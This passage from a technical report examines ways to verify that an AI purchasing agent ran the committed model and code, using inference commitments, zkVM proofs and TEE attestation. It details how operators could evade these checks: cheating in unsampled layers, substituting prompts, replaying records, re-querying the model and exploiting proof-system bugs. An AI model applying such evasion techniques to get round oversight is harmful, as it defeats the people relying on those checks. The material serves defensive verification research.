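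*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) avoids the full rerun. The provider commits to the activations of every layer and sends the client a short fingerprint of them. The verifier then selects some layers, asks for a few values and their inputs, and recomputes those values from the weights. The verifier therefore needs access to the weights but not a GPU.

A LLaMA2-13B run on an A100 takes 10.2 seconds. The provider's extra work adds 0.97% to this, and the check takes 0.12% as long as the run. The table shows the team's comparison with TOPLOC.

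| | TOPLOC | TensorCommitments |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's extra time | 141 ms | 98.6 ms |
| Time to check | 81 ms | 12 ms |
| GPU memory for the verifier | 71.3 GB | None |
| Attacks detected overall | 82.6% | 96.0% |
| Weights reduced to 4 bits | 62% | 90% |
| Weights replaced by a low-rank approximation | 73% | 92% |
| Layers skipped | 97% | 99% |

Baser and colleagues tested their competitor, TOPLOC, themselves, and they designed some of the attacks to leave the last layer, which TOPLOC checks, almost unchanged. TOPLOC's result for 4-bit weights also differs greatly from the figure for DiFR, but the tests and measures differ, so we can't tell from these numbers which method is better.

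A provider can still commit to the values of a false run, and the verifier detects this only if it samples a value that is wrong by more than the tolerance. At a detection rate of 96%, the verifier will soon catch a provider that cheats on every call, but a provider that alters a single toner purchase has about a 1 in 25 chance of escaping detection.

The choice of layers also matters in the method of Baser and colleagues, which ranks layers by their likely influence on the output. If the verifier always checks the top-ranked layers and the provider knows this, the provider can cheat in the others undetected, although only 4.0% of such attacks change the output. If the verifier chooses layers completely at random, 19.8% of attacks go undetected, and 10.6% of all attacks both go undetected and change the output. The method also needs a one-time setup that produces secret numbers, and anyone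 who kept them could make a commitment appear to contain false values.

### Refereed re-execution

In refereed delegation, two providers with the same weights can check each other by running the same request and committing to their intermediate results. The client accepts the reply if both providers agree. Otherwise, a referee finds the first step where the two runs differ and recomputes only that step to determine which provider is wrong. With binary search, the referee can find the first layer that differs among 80 in seven comparisons. The referee needs enough computing power to run one step and access to the weights used in that step.

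Verde applies this method to neural networks. The client can rely on the result if at least one provider is honest, even if it doesn't know which one. If all the providers collude, they return the same false reply and no dispute arises.

Verde uses a library of reproducible operations to keep rounding differences from causing false disputes. According to Song, the library slows 32-bit inference on a single GPU by 58–98%. If this means extra running time, two providers together use three to four times as much computing as one ordinary run. The client pays for the second run even when nobody cheats, unlike in designs that produce a proof only after a dispute.

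Other schemes pay verifiers to rerun requests and require a deposit, which verifiers lose if they report falsely. These verifiers must also hold the model. A company with closed weights would have to share them with an independent firm, because a client who doesn't trust the company can't rely on a second server that it runs. Every firm that reruns the toner request also sees the prompt, including all three offers.

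## Proving the program around the model

A proof system for matrix products helps little with the purchasing agent's program logic, which mostly copies text, compares strings, computes hashes and branches. Developers change this code often, and building a special proof system for every version would be slow and error-prone. A zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM) instead proves the steps of a simple processor, so one proof system works for any program the processor can run.

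### From source code to one short proof

The developer writes the program in an ordinary language such as Rust. A standard compiler turns it into instructions for a simple processor, usually RISC-V, an open design with a small set of basic operations. The zkVM hashes the compiled program to get its program identifier, which plays the same role as the measurement in a TEE.

The zkVM then runs the program and records an execution trace. *Unaligned Incentives* (2025) describes the trace as a table with one row for each clock cycle and columns for the processor's registers, small stores for the values in use. Here is a simplified trace of the agent's budget check for the $430 offer, with two registers, a0 and a1. Each instruction takes four bytes, so addresses rise by four.

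| Cycle | Address | Instruction | a0 afterwards | a1 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Load the price into a0 | 430 | 0 |
| 2 | 104 | Load the balance into a1 | 430 | 500 |
| 3 | 108 | If a1 is less than a0, jump to the code that stops | 430 | 500 |
| 4 | 112 | Subtract a0 from a1 | 430 | 70 |
| 5 | 116 | Store a1 as the new balance | 430 | 70 |

The proof system imposes equations, called constraints, on every pair of neighbouring rows. For the subtraction, the new a1 must equal the old a1 minus a0, and the next address must be four higher. For the jump, the next address depends on the comparison. If the operator tries to buy the $540 toner with $500, the row after cycle 3 must contain the address of the code that stops, so a trace that continues at address 112 breaks the constraint.

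These equations do not yet link the balance loaded in cycle 2 to what was in memory. For that, the zkVM keeps records of the form (address, value, time). Each access takes out the latest record for its address and puts in a new one. If the balance is at address 804, its records are:

| Event | Record taken out | Record put in |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | (804, 500, 0) |
| Load in cycle 2 | (804, 500, 0) | (804, 500, 2) |
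| Store in cycle 5 | (804, 500, 2) | (804, 70, 5) |
| End | (804, 70, 5) | |

Both columns contain the same three records. An operator who claims that the load returned 5,000 must take out (804, 5000, 0), which nobody put in, so the columns no longer match. The verifier can compare the columns at a random point, much as LogUp compares lookups with a table. Another constraint requires every record taken out to be older than the access.

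A long trace does not fit in a GPU's memory, so the zkVM splits it into segments of, for example, a million cycles and proves each one separately, on different machines if necessary. Each proof includes hashes of the processor's state at the start and end of its segment, and the end hash of one segment must match the start hash of the next.

Checking a proof is a computation that the zkVM can prove, so the zkVM can replace two neighbouring segment proofs with a single proof that both are valid and that their states match. Repeating this step is called recursion, and it reduces nine segment proofs to one in four rounds. The final proof is about the same size however long the run is.

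### What the verifier sees

The program identifier, the public inputs and the claimed output are public, according to OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026). The trace, including memory and intermediate values, can stay private. For the toner purchase, the operator could publish the payment and commitments to the old state, the new state and the offers, while hiding the balance and the competing prices.

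When the inputs are hidden, the proof shows only that some private input leads to the public output, and the operator chooses that input. If the program reads a balance from its private input without checking it, the operator can enter $5,000 and get a valid proof. The program must hash the old state and compare the hash with the public commitment before it uses the balance. It must treat the offers and the model's reply the same way.

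Not every zkVM keeps the trace private. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) points out that "ZK" is often misapplied to proofs that are only succinct. If the proof isn't zero-knowledge, a losing seller could learn something about the other offers from it. Even a zero-knowledge proof hides the trace only from the verifier. Whoever computes the proof needs the full trace, so an operator who rents a proving service normally reveals the offers to it.

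### How many instructions the agent needs

On an ordinary processor, some instructions take much longer than others. In a zkVM, most take about the same time to prove, because each one adds to the constraints. *Evaluating Compiler Optimization Impacts on zkVM Performance* (Gassmann, Chaliasos and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects compiler optimizations, using 58 programs on two widely used zkVMs, RISC Zero and SP1. Compilers commonly replace a division with several shifts and additions. In one example, this made the code 3.5 times faster on an ordinary processor but made proving 40% slower on RISC Zero. Standard compiler settings still improved proving time by more than half on average compared with unoptimized code.

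Memory transfers and floating-point arithmetic are especially slow. Moving a block of memory in or out takes roughly 1,130 cycles on RISC Zero. The processor has no floating-point instructions, so the program has to imitate each floating-point operation with many integer instructions. Hashes and signatures would be slow too, but most zkVMs have precompiles for them. A precompile is a built-in set of constraints for one common operation, and it can replace thousands of instructions.

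The table gives rough estimates for the purchasing agent, assuming a prompt of 8,000 bytes, a reply of 800 bytes and no precompiles.

| Part of the program | Basis of the estimate | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Build the prompt from the offers | 10 per byte | 80,000 |
| Cut the prompt into tokens | 1,500 words, 10 table lookups each, 200 per lookup | 3 million |
| Hash the prompt and reply | 138 blocks of 64 bytes, 4,000 per block | 550,000 |
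| Parse the reply | 100 per byte | 80,000 |
| Check the limit and update the balance | The trace above | 5 |
| Verify one digital signature | Ordinary software for a 32-bit processor | 5 million |
| Total | | About 9 million |

The budget rule takes five instructions, and almost all the others are there to ensure that those five run on the right data. Precompiles for the hash and signature would remove more than half of the total. Tokenizing may take more proving work than the table shows, because lookups scattered across a large vocabulary cause many memory transfers.

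A forward pass that produces one token from Llama 4 Maverick takes about 34 billion multiplications and additions, nearly 4,000 times the agent's whole program. If a prover handled a million cycles per second and each operation took only one cycle, proving the program would take nine seconds, proving one token would take more than nine hours, and proving a prompt and reply of 2,200 tokens would take over two years. FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second because sumcheck avoids repeating every multiplication, whereas a zkVM adds a row to its trace for each one. Maverick's 400 billion parameters also take up 200 gigabytes at 4 bits each, so they would not fit in a 32-bit zkVM, which can address only 4 gigabytes.

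Proving speeds depend heavily on the program and the hardware. Gassmann and colleagues describe runs that take milliseconds natively but seconds to hours in a zkVM. The most demanding test is Ethereum, a blockchain whose developers want to replace re-execution of its blocks with proofs. Kadianakis reported in *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2* (2025) that within nine months the time to prove a block fell from 16 minutes to 16 seconds and the cost fell by a factor of 45. By December 2025, zkVMs could prove 99% of blocks in under 10 seconds on the developers' target hardware.

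Proving takes more computation as the number of cycles grows, so outsiders can sometimes increase the prover's work. *Unaligned Incentives* studies a "prover killer" attack on blockchain systems. A toner seller could try something similar by returning a very long product page, so the agent's program needs a limit on input length.

### BAID: the program as the agent's identity

*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a zkVM to tie an agent's identity to the program it runs. Most systems identify an agent by its signing key, but a stolen key can sign the output of any program. The paper's design, BAID, builds the agent's identifier from a commitment to its program, a hash of its configuration, the user it belongs to and a name, then registers the identifier on a blockchain. Someone who steals the key and runs different code cannot produce a valid proof for the registered program.

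An agent works in turns, and separate proofs do not show that the turns happened in the claimed order. If the office received one proof per purchase, the operator could repeat or leave out a purchase. In BAID, the program for each turn therefore first checks the previous turn's proof, so a valid proof of the latest turn implies that the earlier turns were valid and in order.

The chain does not stop the operator from continuing twice from the same point. After the $430 purchase, the operator could extend the same proof in two ways, spending the remaining $70 on paper in one chain and on ink in the other, and both chains would be valid. To prevent this, sellers need an agreed record of the agent's latest state, for example in a smart contract that accepts only one successor to each state.

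Lin and colleagues built a prototype with RISC Zero 1.0 on an Apple M1 computer with 16 GB of memory.

| Step | Time to run | Time to prove | Time to check | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the operator's face with a stored template | 9 ms | 15.0 s | 14 ms | 238 KB |
| Check the configuration | 13 ms | 31.4 s | 28 ms | 488 KB |
| Turn 1 | 17 ms | 40.1 s | 43 ms | 737 KB |
| Turn 2 | 19 ms | 37.7 s | 74 ms | 987 KB |
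| Turn 3 | 15 ms | 38.3 s | 93 ms | 1,236 KB |

Proving time stays close to 40 seconds per turn, which an office can tolerate for a toner order but not for every step of a conversation. The other columns are less encouraging for a long-lived agent. The measured proofs grow by about 250 KB at every step, contrary to the constant size of 150–250 KB stated in the paper's appendix. They grow because the prototype used RISC Zero's composite mode, which keeps the separate proofs instead of compressing them. At this rate, the proof for a thousand turns would be about 250 MB. Recursive compression would fix this but require more proving work, which the measurements do not include.

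The face check proves only that two private lists of numbers are similar, one supposedly from the camera and one from the stored template. Anyone who can read the template can submit it in place of the camera's result, and Lin and colleagues assume that an attacker may control the machine.

BAID calls a remote language model and proves that the reply came from a particular web server. This ties the reply to the company that runs the server, but not to particular weights.

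### Why not rerun the program?

The verifier often does not need a proof for a small program. The agent's nine million instructions take about nine milliseconds on a processor that executes a billion per second. Unlike floating-point inference on a GPU, this code gives exactly the same result each time, provided the operator has logged everything the code read from the network and the clock. An office with the log can rerun the program and check whether it produces the same payment.

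Allen and colleagues write that checking a proof typically takes much less work than repeating the computation. But in every row of BAID's table, checking the proof takes longer than running the program did, and by the third turn it takes six times as long. A verifier who is allowed to see all the inputs therefore saves no work by checking the proof instead of rerunning the program, and the proof adds 40 seconds of work for the operator.

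The strongest reason to use a proof is secrecy. The losing seller cannot rerun the program without seeing the other offers, and Grigor and colleagues assume that a verifier may try to extract the agent's access keys or proprietary prompts. A zero-knowledge proof protects the offers, keys and prompts. It can also keep the code private, though nobody can tell from an identifier alone what the code does. An auditor trusted by both sides could read the code and confirm that the program with this identifier never exceeds its balance.

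A long history is a weaker reason to use a compressed proof than it may seem. Ten thousand purchases take 90 billion instructions, which one processor core can repeat in about 90 seconds from about 88 MB of logs. Proving the same history at a million cycles per second would take 25 hours. A compressed proof helps mainly when the verifier never received the logs, isn't allowed to see them, or has very little computing power, as a phone or another agent might.

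A smart contract has several of these limitations. Every computer that runs the blockchain repeats the contract's work, which makes it expensive. Anything sent to a public blockchain is also visible to everyone, so rerunning the agent there would publish all three offers. In BAID, registering a user on Ethereum includes checking an identity proof and consumes 390,325 gas, the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation. Each computer runs the check once, however long the original program ran. This is also why proofs suit Ethereum's own blocks, where one prover can save thousands of verifiers from repeating the same work, while a toner purchase has at most a handful of verifiers.

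### Bugs that let false proofs through

Soundness is a property of the mathematical protocol, which the software may implement incorrectly. In 2025, researchers found that RISC Zero lacked a constraint keeping an instruction's two inputs separate. HackenProof's *Circuit Breaker* explains that a dishonest prover could treat both as the same value in instructions such as division and remainder. If the agent divided $430 by 10 cartridges to get a unit price, the operator could prove that the answer was $1, since any number divided by itself is 1.

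OtterSec found another error in six proof systems, namely Jolt, Nexus, Cairo-M, Ceno, Expander and Binius64. It concerned the random numbers that both sides derive by hashing the prover's earlier messages. Suppose the verifier checks whether

7v + 12 = 40

where v is a value the prover claims and the numbers 7 and 12 come from the hash. If v went into the hash first, changing v would change the 7 and the 12 as well. The six systems left some such values out. The prover could therefore see the equation before choosing v, and solve it to get v = 4, whether or not that value was true. The real equations were larger, but most were still easy to solve. OtterSec used the method to prove a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, which has none.

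The developers fixed these flaws between October 2025 and March 2026, usually with one or two lines of code. OtterSec gives several reasons why so many teams made the same mistake. Academic papers usually describe a live verifier who picks random numbers, and leave programmers to work out what to hash. Hashing also takes time, so developers are tempted to leave values out. Ordinary tests miss the mistake because they run an honest prover, which never exploits it.

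Similar errors keep appearing. zkSecurity's *Breaking Jolt’s Verifier with an Unbound Uni-Skip Claim* describes a different flaw in Jolt, which let a prover forge a proof of a run that never happened. Jolt's verifier accepted the prover's value for a polynomial without computing it. In the earlier sumcheck example, the equivalent mistake would be accepting the provider's claim that g(9) is 95. Code changes can also introduce flaws after an audit. In June 2026, a rewrite of Stwo, StarkWare's prover, removed a check that auditors had relied on eleven months earlier. According to the company Axiom, its AI auditor caught the resulting soundness bug shortly afterwards, and StarkWare fixed it.

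Gassmann and colleagues accidentally found a serious bug in SP1 while searching for faster compiler settings. One combination of settings reduced a program's cycle count by 59%. The program had silently stopped midway, but SP1 still produced a proof that passed verification. The same could have happened with an agent that stopped before its budget check. SP1's developers have since fixed the bug.

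Other bugs prevent honest operators from proving valid runs. In *Introducing zkvmBlast*, Chaliasos, Ochoa and Thakore (2026) ran the same programs on several zkVMs and compared the results with a reference simulator. They found seven bugs in SP1, Pico and OpenVM that either made a valid run impossible to prove or made the zkVM depart from the RISC-V specification. With a bug of the first kind, the purchasing agent might pay for the toner and then be unable to prove that it followed its rules.

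The verifier cannot distinguish a forged proof from a valid one. The security company Cantina advises anyone who relies on proofs to have a way to switch verification off, because exploitation often leaves nothing to detect. An auditor who checks the toner purchase a year later should use the corrected verifier or, if the logs survive, rerun the program.

### Security levels that rested on conjectures

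Even a correct implementation may be less secure than its designers stated. Many zkVMs encode the trace with a Reed–Solomon code, a type of error-correcting code, and check it at random positions, much as Sable does with its weights. A false encoding that differs from every valid one in a share δ of its positions escapes t checks with probability

(1 − δ)^t

Assuming a larger δ lets designers use fewer checks and make smaller proofs. For a code that makes the data four times as long, and ignoring smaller terms, the method is proven safe for δ up to about 1/2. Designers conjectured that it remained safe up to about 3/4. With 50 checks, the chance of escape is 2^−50 (50-bit security) under the proven limit and 2^−100 (100-bit security) if the conjecture holds. zkSecurity's *Proximity Gaps* describes the choice as trading mathematical guarantees for performance.

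In November 2025, *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025) disproved the strongest form of the conjecture, in three versions that supported the security claims of several widely used methods, and proposed weaker versions to replace them. In April 2026, *Failure of proximity gaps close to capacity* (Krachun, Kazanin and Haböck, 2026) added another negative result near the upper limit. Nobody knows what is safe between the proven range and the disproved one.

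Kadianakis warned that a system advertised at 100 bits of security might offer only 80, which would make forgery about a million times easier. The Ethereum Foundation asked zkVM teams to reach 100 bits without conjectures by May 2026 and 128 bits by the end of the year, with final proofs of at most 600 and then 300 KiB. Meeting the security and size targets together is difficult because more security usually means larger proofs. The Ethereum Foundation's *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the 128-bit guarantee of deployed systems still held in full only if the remaining conjectures were true.

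This matters for a blockchain that protects hundreds of billions of dollars, but much less for the purchasing agent. An attacker facing 80-bit security still needs about 10^24 attempts, which would cost far more than the profit from selling one batch of toner. The implementation bugs are a greater danger to the agent, because an attacker could exploit some of them by solving a few equations.

### When the identifier and the source code differ

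The proof covers compiled instructions, but the office and the sellers read source code. An operator could publish a program with a budget check, compile another without it, and register the second program's identifier, and every proof would still be valid. As with a TEE's measurement, the remedy is a reproducible build, which requires the builder to also publish the exact compiler version and settings. Gassmann and colleagues compiled each of their programs with 71 sets of compiler options, and any option that changes the instructions also changes the identifier.

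The source includes every library that the program uses. In July 2026, zkSecurity's *AI meets Cryptography 2* reported a critical flaw in a library for OpenVM programs. The library checks pairing equations, which some digital signature schemes rely on, and the flaw let a malicious prover make any such equation pass the check, even if it was false. An agent that used the library to check a seller's signature could have accepted a forged one. OpenVM's proof system worked correctly, so the proof would have shown that the published program accepted the signature. OpenVM 1.6.0 fixes the library, but a program compiled with the old version keeps its old identifier, and its proofs remain valid until verifiers stop accepting that identifier.

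## Joining an attested forward pass to a proved program

A zkVM can prove that the purchasing agent's code handled a reply correctly, but the reply enters the zkVM as a private input, and the operator could have written it. A TEE can sign a record of where the reply came from, but the record doesn't cover what the agent did with the reply. The hybrid design feeds the signed record into the zkVM, where the agent's program rejects any reply that lacks one. The prover then handles one signature and a few hashes instead of the forward pass.

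Suppose the office pays a hosting company, the operator, to run the agent. The office keeps the money for all its agents in one smart contract and wants each agent's remaining balance to stay private. The contract is the verifier and pays only when it receives a valid proof. If the $500 limit were public, the contract could enforce it without a proof by comparing two numbers.

### What the office publishes first

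Grigor and colleagues give every agent an Agent Identity Document. It lists the agent's components, and for each one it includes the keys and parameters that a verifier needs to check the evidence. The hash of the document is the agent's identifier. For the purchasing agent, the document would contain:

- the program identifier of the compiled agent code;
- commitments to the model's weights, tokenizer and number formats, and the sampling settings;
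- the accepted measurements of the virtual machine and the GPU firmware;
- the hash of the chip maker's root certificate;
- the hash of the starting state, which consists of the $500 balance, turn number 0 and a secret random number.

Any change to the document produces a new identifier, so the operator cannot quietly switch to a weaker rule. *KNOX* (2026), a design for supervising generative models with trusted hardware, similarly prevents anyone from later substituting a more permissive policy. Its TEE signs the hash of an agent's policy together with the hashes of the prompt and regulations behind it.

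The list of accepted measurements is a problem when the provider keeps its serving program secret, because outsiders cannot calculate the measurement themselves. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, proposes two further TEEs. One compiles the secret source code and signs the source's hash together with the compiled program's measurement. The other runs automated audits on the source and signs the same hash together with the findings. If the source hashes in the two statements match, and the running server has the measurement in the first statement, a verifier knows that the server's code passed those audits. The prototype runs one security scanner for Python code. Passing such a scan is much weaker evidence than a human reading of the source, and it wouldn't show that the program hashes the weights it loads.

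### One purchase, step by step

1. The agent reads its state and fetches the three offers. The published code B builds the prompt x and always lists the offers in the same order.
2. The operator computes a commitment c to the prompt and a request identifier q = H(agent, turn, h, c), where h is the hash of the current state. It registers q with the contract.
3. A randomness beacon, a public service that issues a new random number at fixed times, publishes its next value b.
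4. The TEE receives the prompt, q and b. It computes c from the tokens it actually gives to the model, derives the sampling seed as H(q, b), and runs the model. It returns the reply, "Take the $430 offer", with a signed record that contains q, c, b, the model hashes, the settings and a commitment to the reply.
5. The operator starts the zkVM with the state, the offers, the reply and the record as private inputs. The program hashes the state, rebuilds the prompt from the offers, recomputes c and q, compares them with the record and checks the signature.
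6. The program parses the reply with the published code A and compares $430 with the $500 balance. It outputs the payment and the hash h′ of the new state, which consists of a $70 balance, turn number 1 and a new random number.
7. The contract checks the proof and its public values, makes the payment and stores h′.

The agent's code runs twice, once live to prepare the request and once in the zkVM. The payment has to wait for the second run.

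Published designs for the signed record come close to what step 4 requires. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the measured code hashes the weights once at startup and signs

Sign(H(system prompt, signed inputs, signed model hash, output), nonce)

for each call. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) likewise combines a measurement with a commitment to the input and the response. The formula has no separate field for the sampling seed or for the turn, and the purchasing agent needs both.

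Tokenizing the prompt accounts for about three million of the nine million instructions in the earlier estimate. The zkVM can skip this work if the record commits to the text of the prompt and the TEE tokenizes it with the committed tokenizer. This weakens security very little, because anyone who can make the TEE tokenize the prompt incorrectly can also make it sign a false reply.

### What the contract has to check

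The certificate chain behind the TEE's signing key doesn't change between purchases, so the operator can prove it once, when the serving program starts, and the contract can store the key for a limited time. This first proof has the following public values.

| Public value in the proof for the signing key | What the contract compares it with |
|---|---|
| Identifier of the program that checked the quote | The published identifier |
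| Hash of the root certificate | The hash of Intel's real root certificate |
| Measurement and settings of the virtual machine | The accepted measurements, with debugging switched off |
| Security status of the processor, and any known flaws | The statuses that the office accepts |
| Edition number of Intel's security data | The newest edition known to the contract |
| Period in which all the certificates and lists are valid | The contract's own clock |
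| Nonce | The number that the contract issued for this registration |
| Signing key | Nothing; the contract stores it if the other checks pass |

The proof for each purchase has its own list.

| Public value in the proof for a purchase | What the contract compares it with |
|---|---|
| Identifier of the agent's program | The published identifier |
| Agent and contract | This agent and this contract |
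| Hash of the old state | The latest hash that the contract has stored |
| Request identifier | The request registered for this turn |
| Beacon value | The first value published after the registration |
| Model commitments and sampling settings | The published ones |
| Signing key of the TEE | A key that the contract has stored and that has not expired |
| Key of the service that authenticated the offers | The published key |
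| Commitment to the offers | Nothing; each seller can later check that it includes their own offer |
| Payee and amount | The payment that the contract is about to make |
| Hash of the new state | Nothing; the contract stores it for the next turn |

The office can compile fixed values, such as the model commitments, into the program. The program identifier then covers them, but every model change requires a new identifier. Any other value in the two lists must be public, because the operator chooses the private inputs and could otherwise supply its own list of accepted measurements.

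The GPU must be attested too. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) embeds NVIDIA's report in the user data field of the Intel quote, so that the quote's signature covers both. NVIDIA's own signature still has to be checked. The zkVM can check it, which requires more proving, or the measured program can check it at startup and refuse to create a signing key if the check fails. An auditor should confirm that the program does refuse, because Venice's gateway recorded failed checks and continued anyway.

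### Attestation checks inside a zkVM

Checking an Intel quote takes about nine signature checks. Two cover the quote itself and the Intel program that issued it, and the others cover certificates, revocation lists and security data. Without precompiles, each check takes five million instructions, so the total is about 45 million, five times as many as the agent's whole program takes. Several blockchain companies have still built programs that check quotes inside a proof, because a contract that checks a quote directly has to do all this work on the blockchain.

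Automata Network's *Automata DCAP Attestation* supports both direct checks on the blockchain and zkVM proofs for quotes from DCAP, Intel's system for checking quotes in data centres. A direct check gives an immediate result but uses about 4 to 5 million gas, at least ten times as much as registering a user in BAID. With a zkVM, the operator waits a few minutes for the proof, but the contract does much less computation. The contracts run on more than 20 blockchain networks and accept proofs from three zkVMs. A cautious office could require proofs from two of them, so that a soundness bug in one would not be enough for a forgery. Espresso Systems' *zk attestation verification* describes how the company switched to proofs after an Ethereum upgrade changed gas prices and made direct checks of Amazon's TEE attestations infeasible on the networks it serves.

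Proving times have varied from hours to minutes. *Leverage Zero Knowledge in SGX Remote Attestation* reports an early attempt without a GPU, and *Attestation verifier PoC using Risczero* compares several machines on one step of checking an Amazon attestation. reliqlabs' *zkDCAP* proves Intel TDX quotes.

| Source | What the zkVM checks | Hardware | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Leverage Zero Knowledge in SGX Remote Attestation* | Intel SGX quote, in RISC Zero | 64-core CPU | 8 hours |
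| *Attestation verifier PoC using Risczero* | Signature step of an Amazon attestation, in RISC Zero | 8-core CPU | About 2.5 hours |
| *Attestation verifier PoC using Risczero* | The same | Two Xeon CPUs | About 22 minutes |
| *Attestation verifier PoC using Risczero* | The same | H100 GPU | About 2.5 minutes, or 5.5 with a compressed proof for contracts |
| Automata Network | Intel quote, in RISC Zero | Not stated | 2 to 5 minutes |
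| Automata Network | Intel quote, in SP1 | Not stated | Under 2 minutes |
| reliqlabs | Intel TDX quote without its certificate chain, in SP1 | 24 virtual CPU cores | About 7 minutes |

Part of the improvement comes from precompiles. Automata Network's *Automata DCAP Rust Library* (2024) tells developers to replace the standard libraries for hashes and elliptic-curve arithmetic with versions adapted to each zkVM. An ordinary attestation of a TDX virtual machine with an H200 GPU took 1.16 seconds in *EnclaveX*, on a pre-production system that had to skip one of Intel's checks. The two to seven minutes needed for a proof is about 100 to 360 times as long. The proof is meant for contracts and for verifiers who are not allowed to see the evidence, and an office that checks quotes on its own computer has no reason to accept this delay.

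The reliqlabs entry covers less than the others. In its working version, the operator's computer checks the certificate chain outside the zkVM and passes the result in. An operator who lies about that result could make a quote signed with an invented key look valid, unless the verifier checks the chain separately. The project also has a fuller version that includes these steps.

reliqlabs also found that SP1's GPU prover crashes on a GPU in confidential mode, because this mode disables a memory function that the prover calls. An operator therefore cannot run the attested model and this prover on the same GPU without restarting it in ordinary mode. It can use the CPU, buy a second GPU, or rent a proving service. Renting is harmless for the quote, but for a purchase it would reveal the offers to the service.

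The stored key should expire quickly, so that an intruder who copies it cannot use it for long. Virtual machines in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware* re-attest about every 72 minutes, each time with a new nonce. An operator could keep up with this schedule at the proving times in the table.

### What goes wrong when a field is missing

An operator can substitute a different prompt if the program checks the signature on the record but doesn't compare the prompt commitment. The operator asks the genuine model to repeat the sentence "Take the $465 offer", receives a genuine record, and gives the reply to the program. The TEE ran the committed model and the program parsed the reply correctly, but the model never saw the offers. To prevent this, the program rebuilds the prompt and requires the record to contain a commitment to that prompt. Imamura defends against the same kind of attack,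 called mix-and-match, by checking that separately valid certificates contain the same hashes.

The request identifier prevents replay. Without it, an operator could keep a record from a month in which the $465 seller had the best price and present it again when the same prompt recurs. The identifier includes the turn number and the state, so it differs for every purchase, and the contract accepts each identifier only once. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026), a design for checking the bills of language-model services, uses a similar value called a nullifier, which the auditor recomputes from the receipt to detect a receipt submitted twice. The design also links each receipt to the preceding one, and it works whether a TEE or a cryptographic proof backs the receipt.

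**Dropped turns.** If the contract doesn't check the hash of the old state, the operator can buy the $430 toner, restore the earlier state, which still has $500, and spend the money again. A hash chain exposes changes to past entries. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) uses one for the transcripts of an auditing agent in a TEE, and in the audit log of *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026), altering one entry invalidates all later ones. But a chain with its last entries cut off is still valid, so the contract stores the latest hash.

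Every registered request must lead to a new state, even if the agent buys nothing. Otherwise, if the model answered "Wait until Monday, when the price falls", an operator who wants the sale today could discard that reply and ask again. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* adds another link by allowing a signed receipt for a completed action to be a precondition for the next one. The agent could then refuse to order paper until it has the receipt for the toner payment.

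**Old firmware.** Intel regularly publishes numbered editions of its security data, which list vulnerable firmware versions. Its service can also supply editions up to about 12 months old, to give customers time to update. An operator with vulnerable firmware can therefore use an edition from before the flaw became known, and the program will correctly return "UpToDate" for that edition. For this reason, datachainlab's *zkDCAP* outputs the lowest edition number among the data it used, and the contract compares it with the newest number. Someone has to keep the contract's number current. In datachainlab's own client, one operator who regularly fetches Intel's latest data is enough.

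Expired data causes a similar problem, because a zkVM has no clock and the operator could supply a false time. To solve this, datachainlab's program outputs the period in which all the data is valid, and the contract checks that the current block's timestamp falls within it. For example, if one list is valid from 1 to 31 October and another from 10 October to 9 November, the program outputs 10 to 31 October. Developers have missed such checks. OpenZeppelin (2025) describes a critical patch that made a contract check the issue and expiry dates of Intel's data.

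**Repeated querying.** Suppose the model names the $465 seller in 10% of its replies. An operator who can ask ten times and submit one record gets the answer it wants with probability

1 − 0.9^10

or about 65%, and with 30 attempts about 96%. Each record is genuine. Imamura notes the same weakness in audits, where a developer can run many and show only the favourable results.

The beacon addresses this because the operator must register its request before it can know the seed. If the seed depended only on q, the operator could try different random numbers in the prompt commitment, each of which gives a different q, until one produced the reply it wanted. With registration first, each request has one seed. The operator can still look at the reply, claim that the server crashed and register a new request. The contract can count these failures and freeze the agent after the second, which limits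 the operator to two attempts and, in this example, a 19% chance of getting the reply it wants.

The operator can also vary the offers, for instance by refetching the pages until the cheapest seller is out of stock. The office can limit this by fixing in advance when the agent fetches each page.

### What the composition theorem guarantees

Grigor and colleagues prove a theorem about combined evidence of this kind. Their framework, VET, treats the language model and each tool as a component with its own proof system. Each proof system is sound against a certain class of adversaries, Adv, and the theorem states that the combined evidence is sound against

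Adv(agent) = Adv(model) ∩ Adv(tool 1) ∩ … ∩ Adv(tool n)

The symbol ∩ means intersection, so the guarantee holds only against adversaries in every class, that is, those who can break none of the parts.

The proof works by contradiction. The verifier checks every component's evidence and that the pieces fit together into one transcript. If it accepts an output that the agent never produced, at least one piece of evidence must be forged, which contradicts the soundness of that component. The chances of forgery add up over the components and turns. For a thousand purchases with three cryptographic checks each, and a 2^−100 chance of forgery per check, the total chance is at most 3,000 × 2^−100, or about 2^−88.

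For attestation, the class of adversaries matters more than this sum. A TEE is sound against a remote intruder but not against an operator with a memory interposer and a stolen key, who can forge a record every time. The zkVM is sound against both. The theorem covers only adversaries against whom both components are sound, so it covers the intruder but gives no guarantee about the transcript as a whole against the operator, however many of its parts are proved cryptographically.

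A zkVM cannot make up for a forged attestation. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the TEE.fail researchers demonstrated a forged TDX quote, with nonsensical measurements, against Automata's on-chain verification on a test network. The signature on such a quote is mathematically valid, so a zkVM proof that the signature was checked correctly is also valid.

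The theorem also assumes that outside services do not collude with the operator.

### Guarantees that survive a broken TEE

The theorem treats the transcript as one claim, but the office cares about several claims, and some of them depend on fewer parts. Take an operator who can sign any record it likes. The proof for a purchase still shows that, for some reply y,

(a, s′) = A(s, d, y)

The code A compares the price with the balance before it pays. Whatever the values of s, d and y, its output therefore satisfies

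0 ≤ amount(a) ≤ balance(s)

balance(s′) = balance(s) − amount(a)

Because these statements hold for every y, they also hold for a reply that the operator invented. The contract links each old state to the previous new state, so the amounts can be added up over all the purchases:

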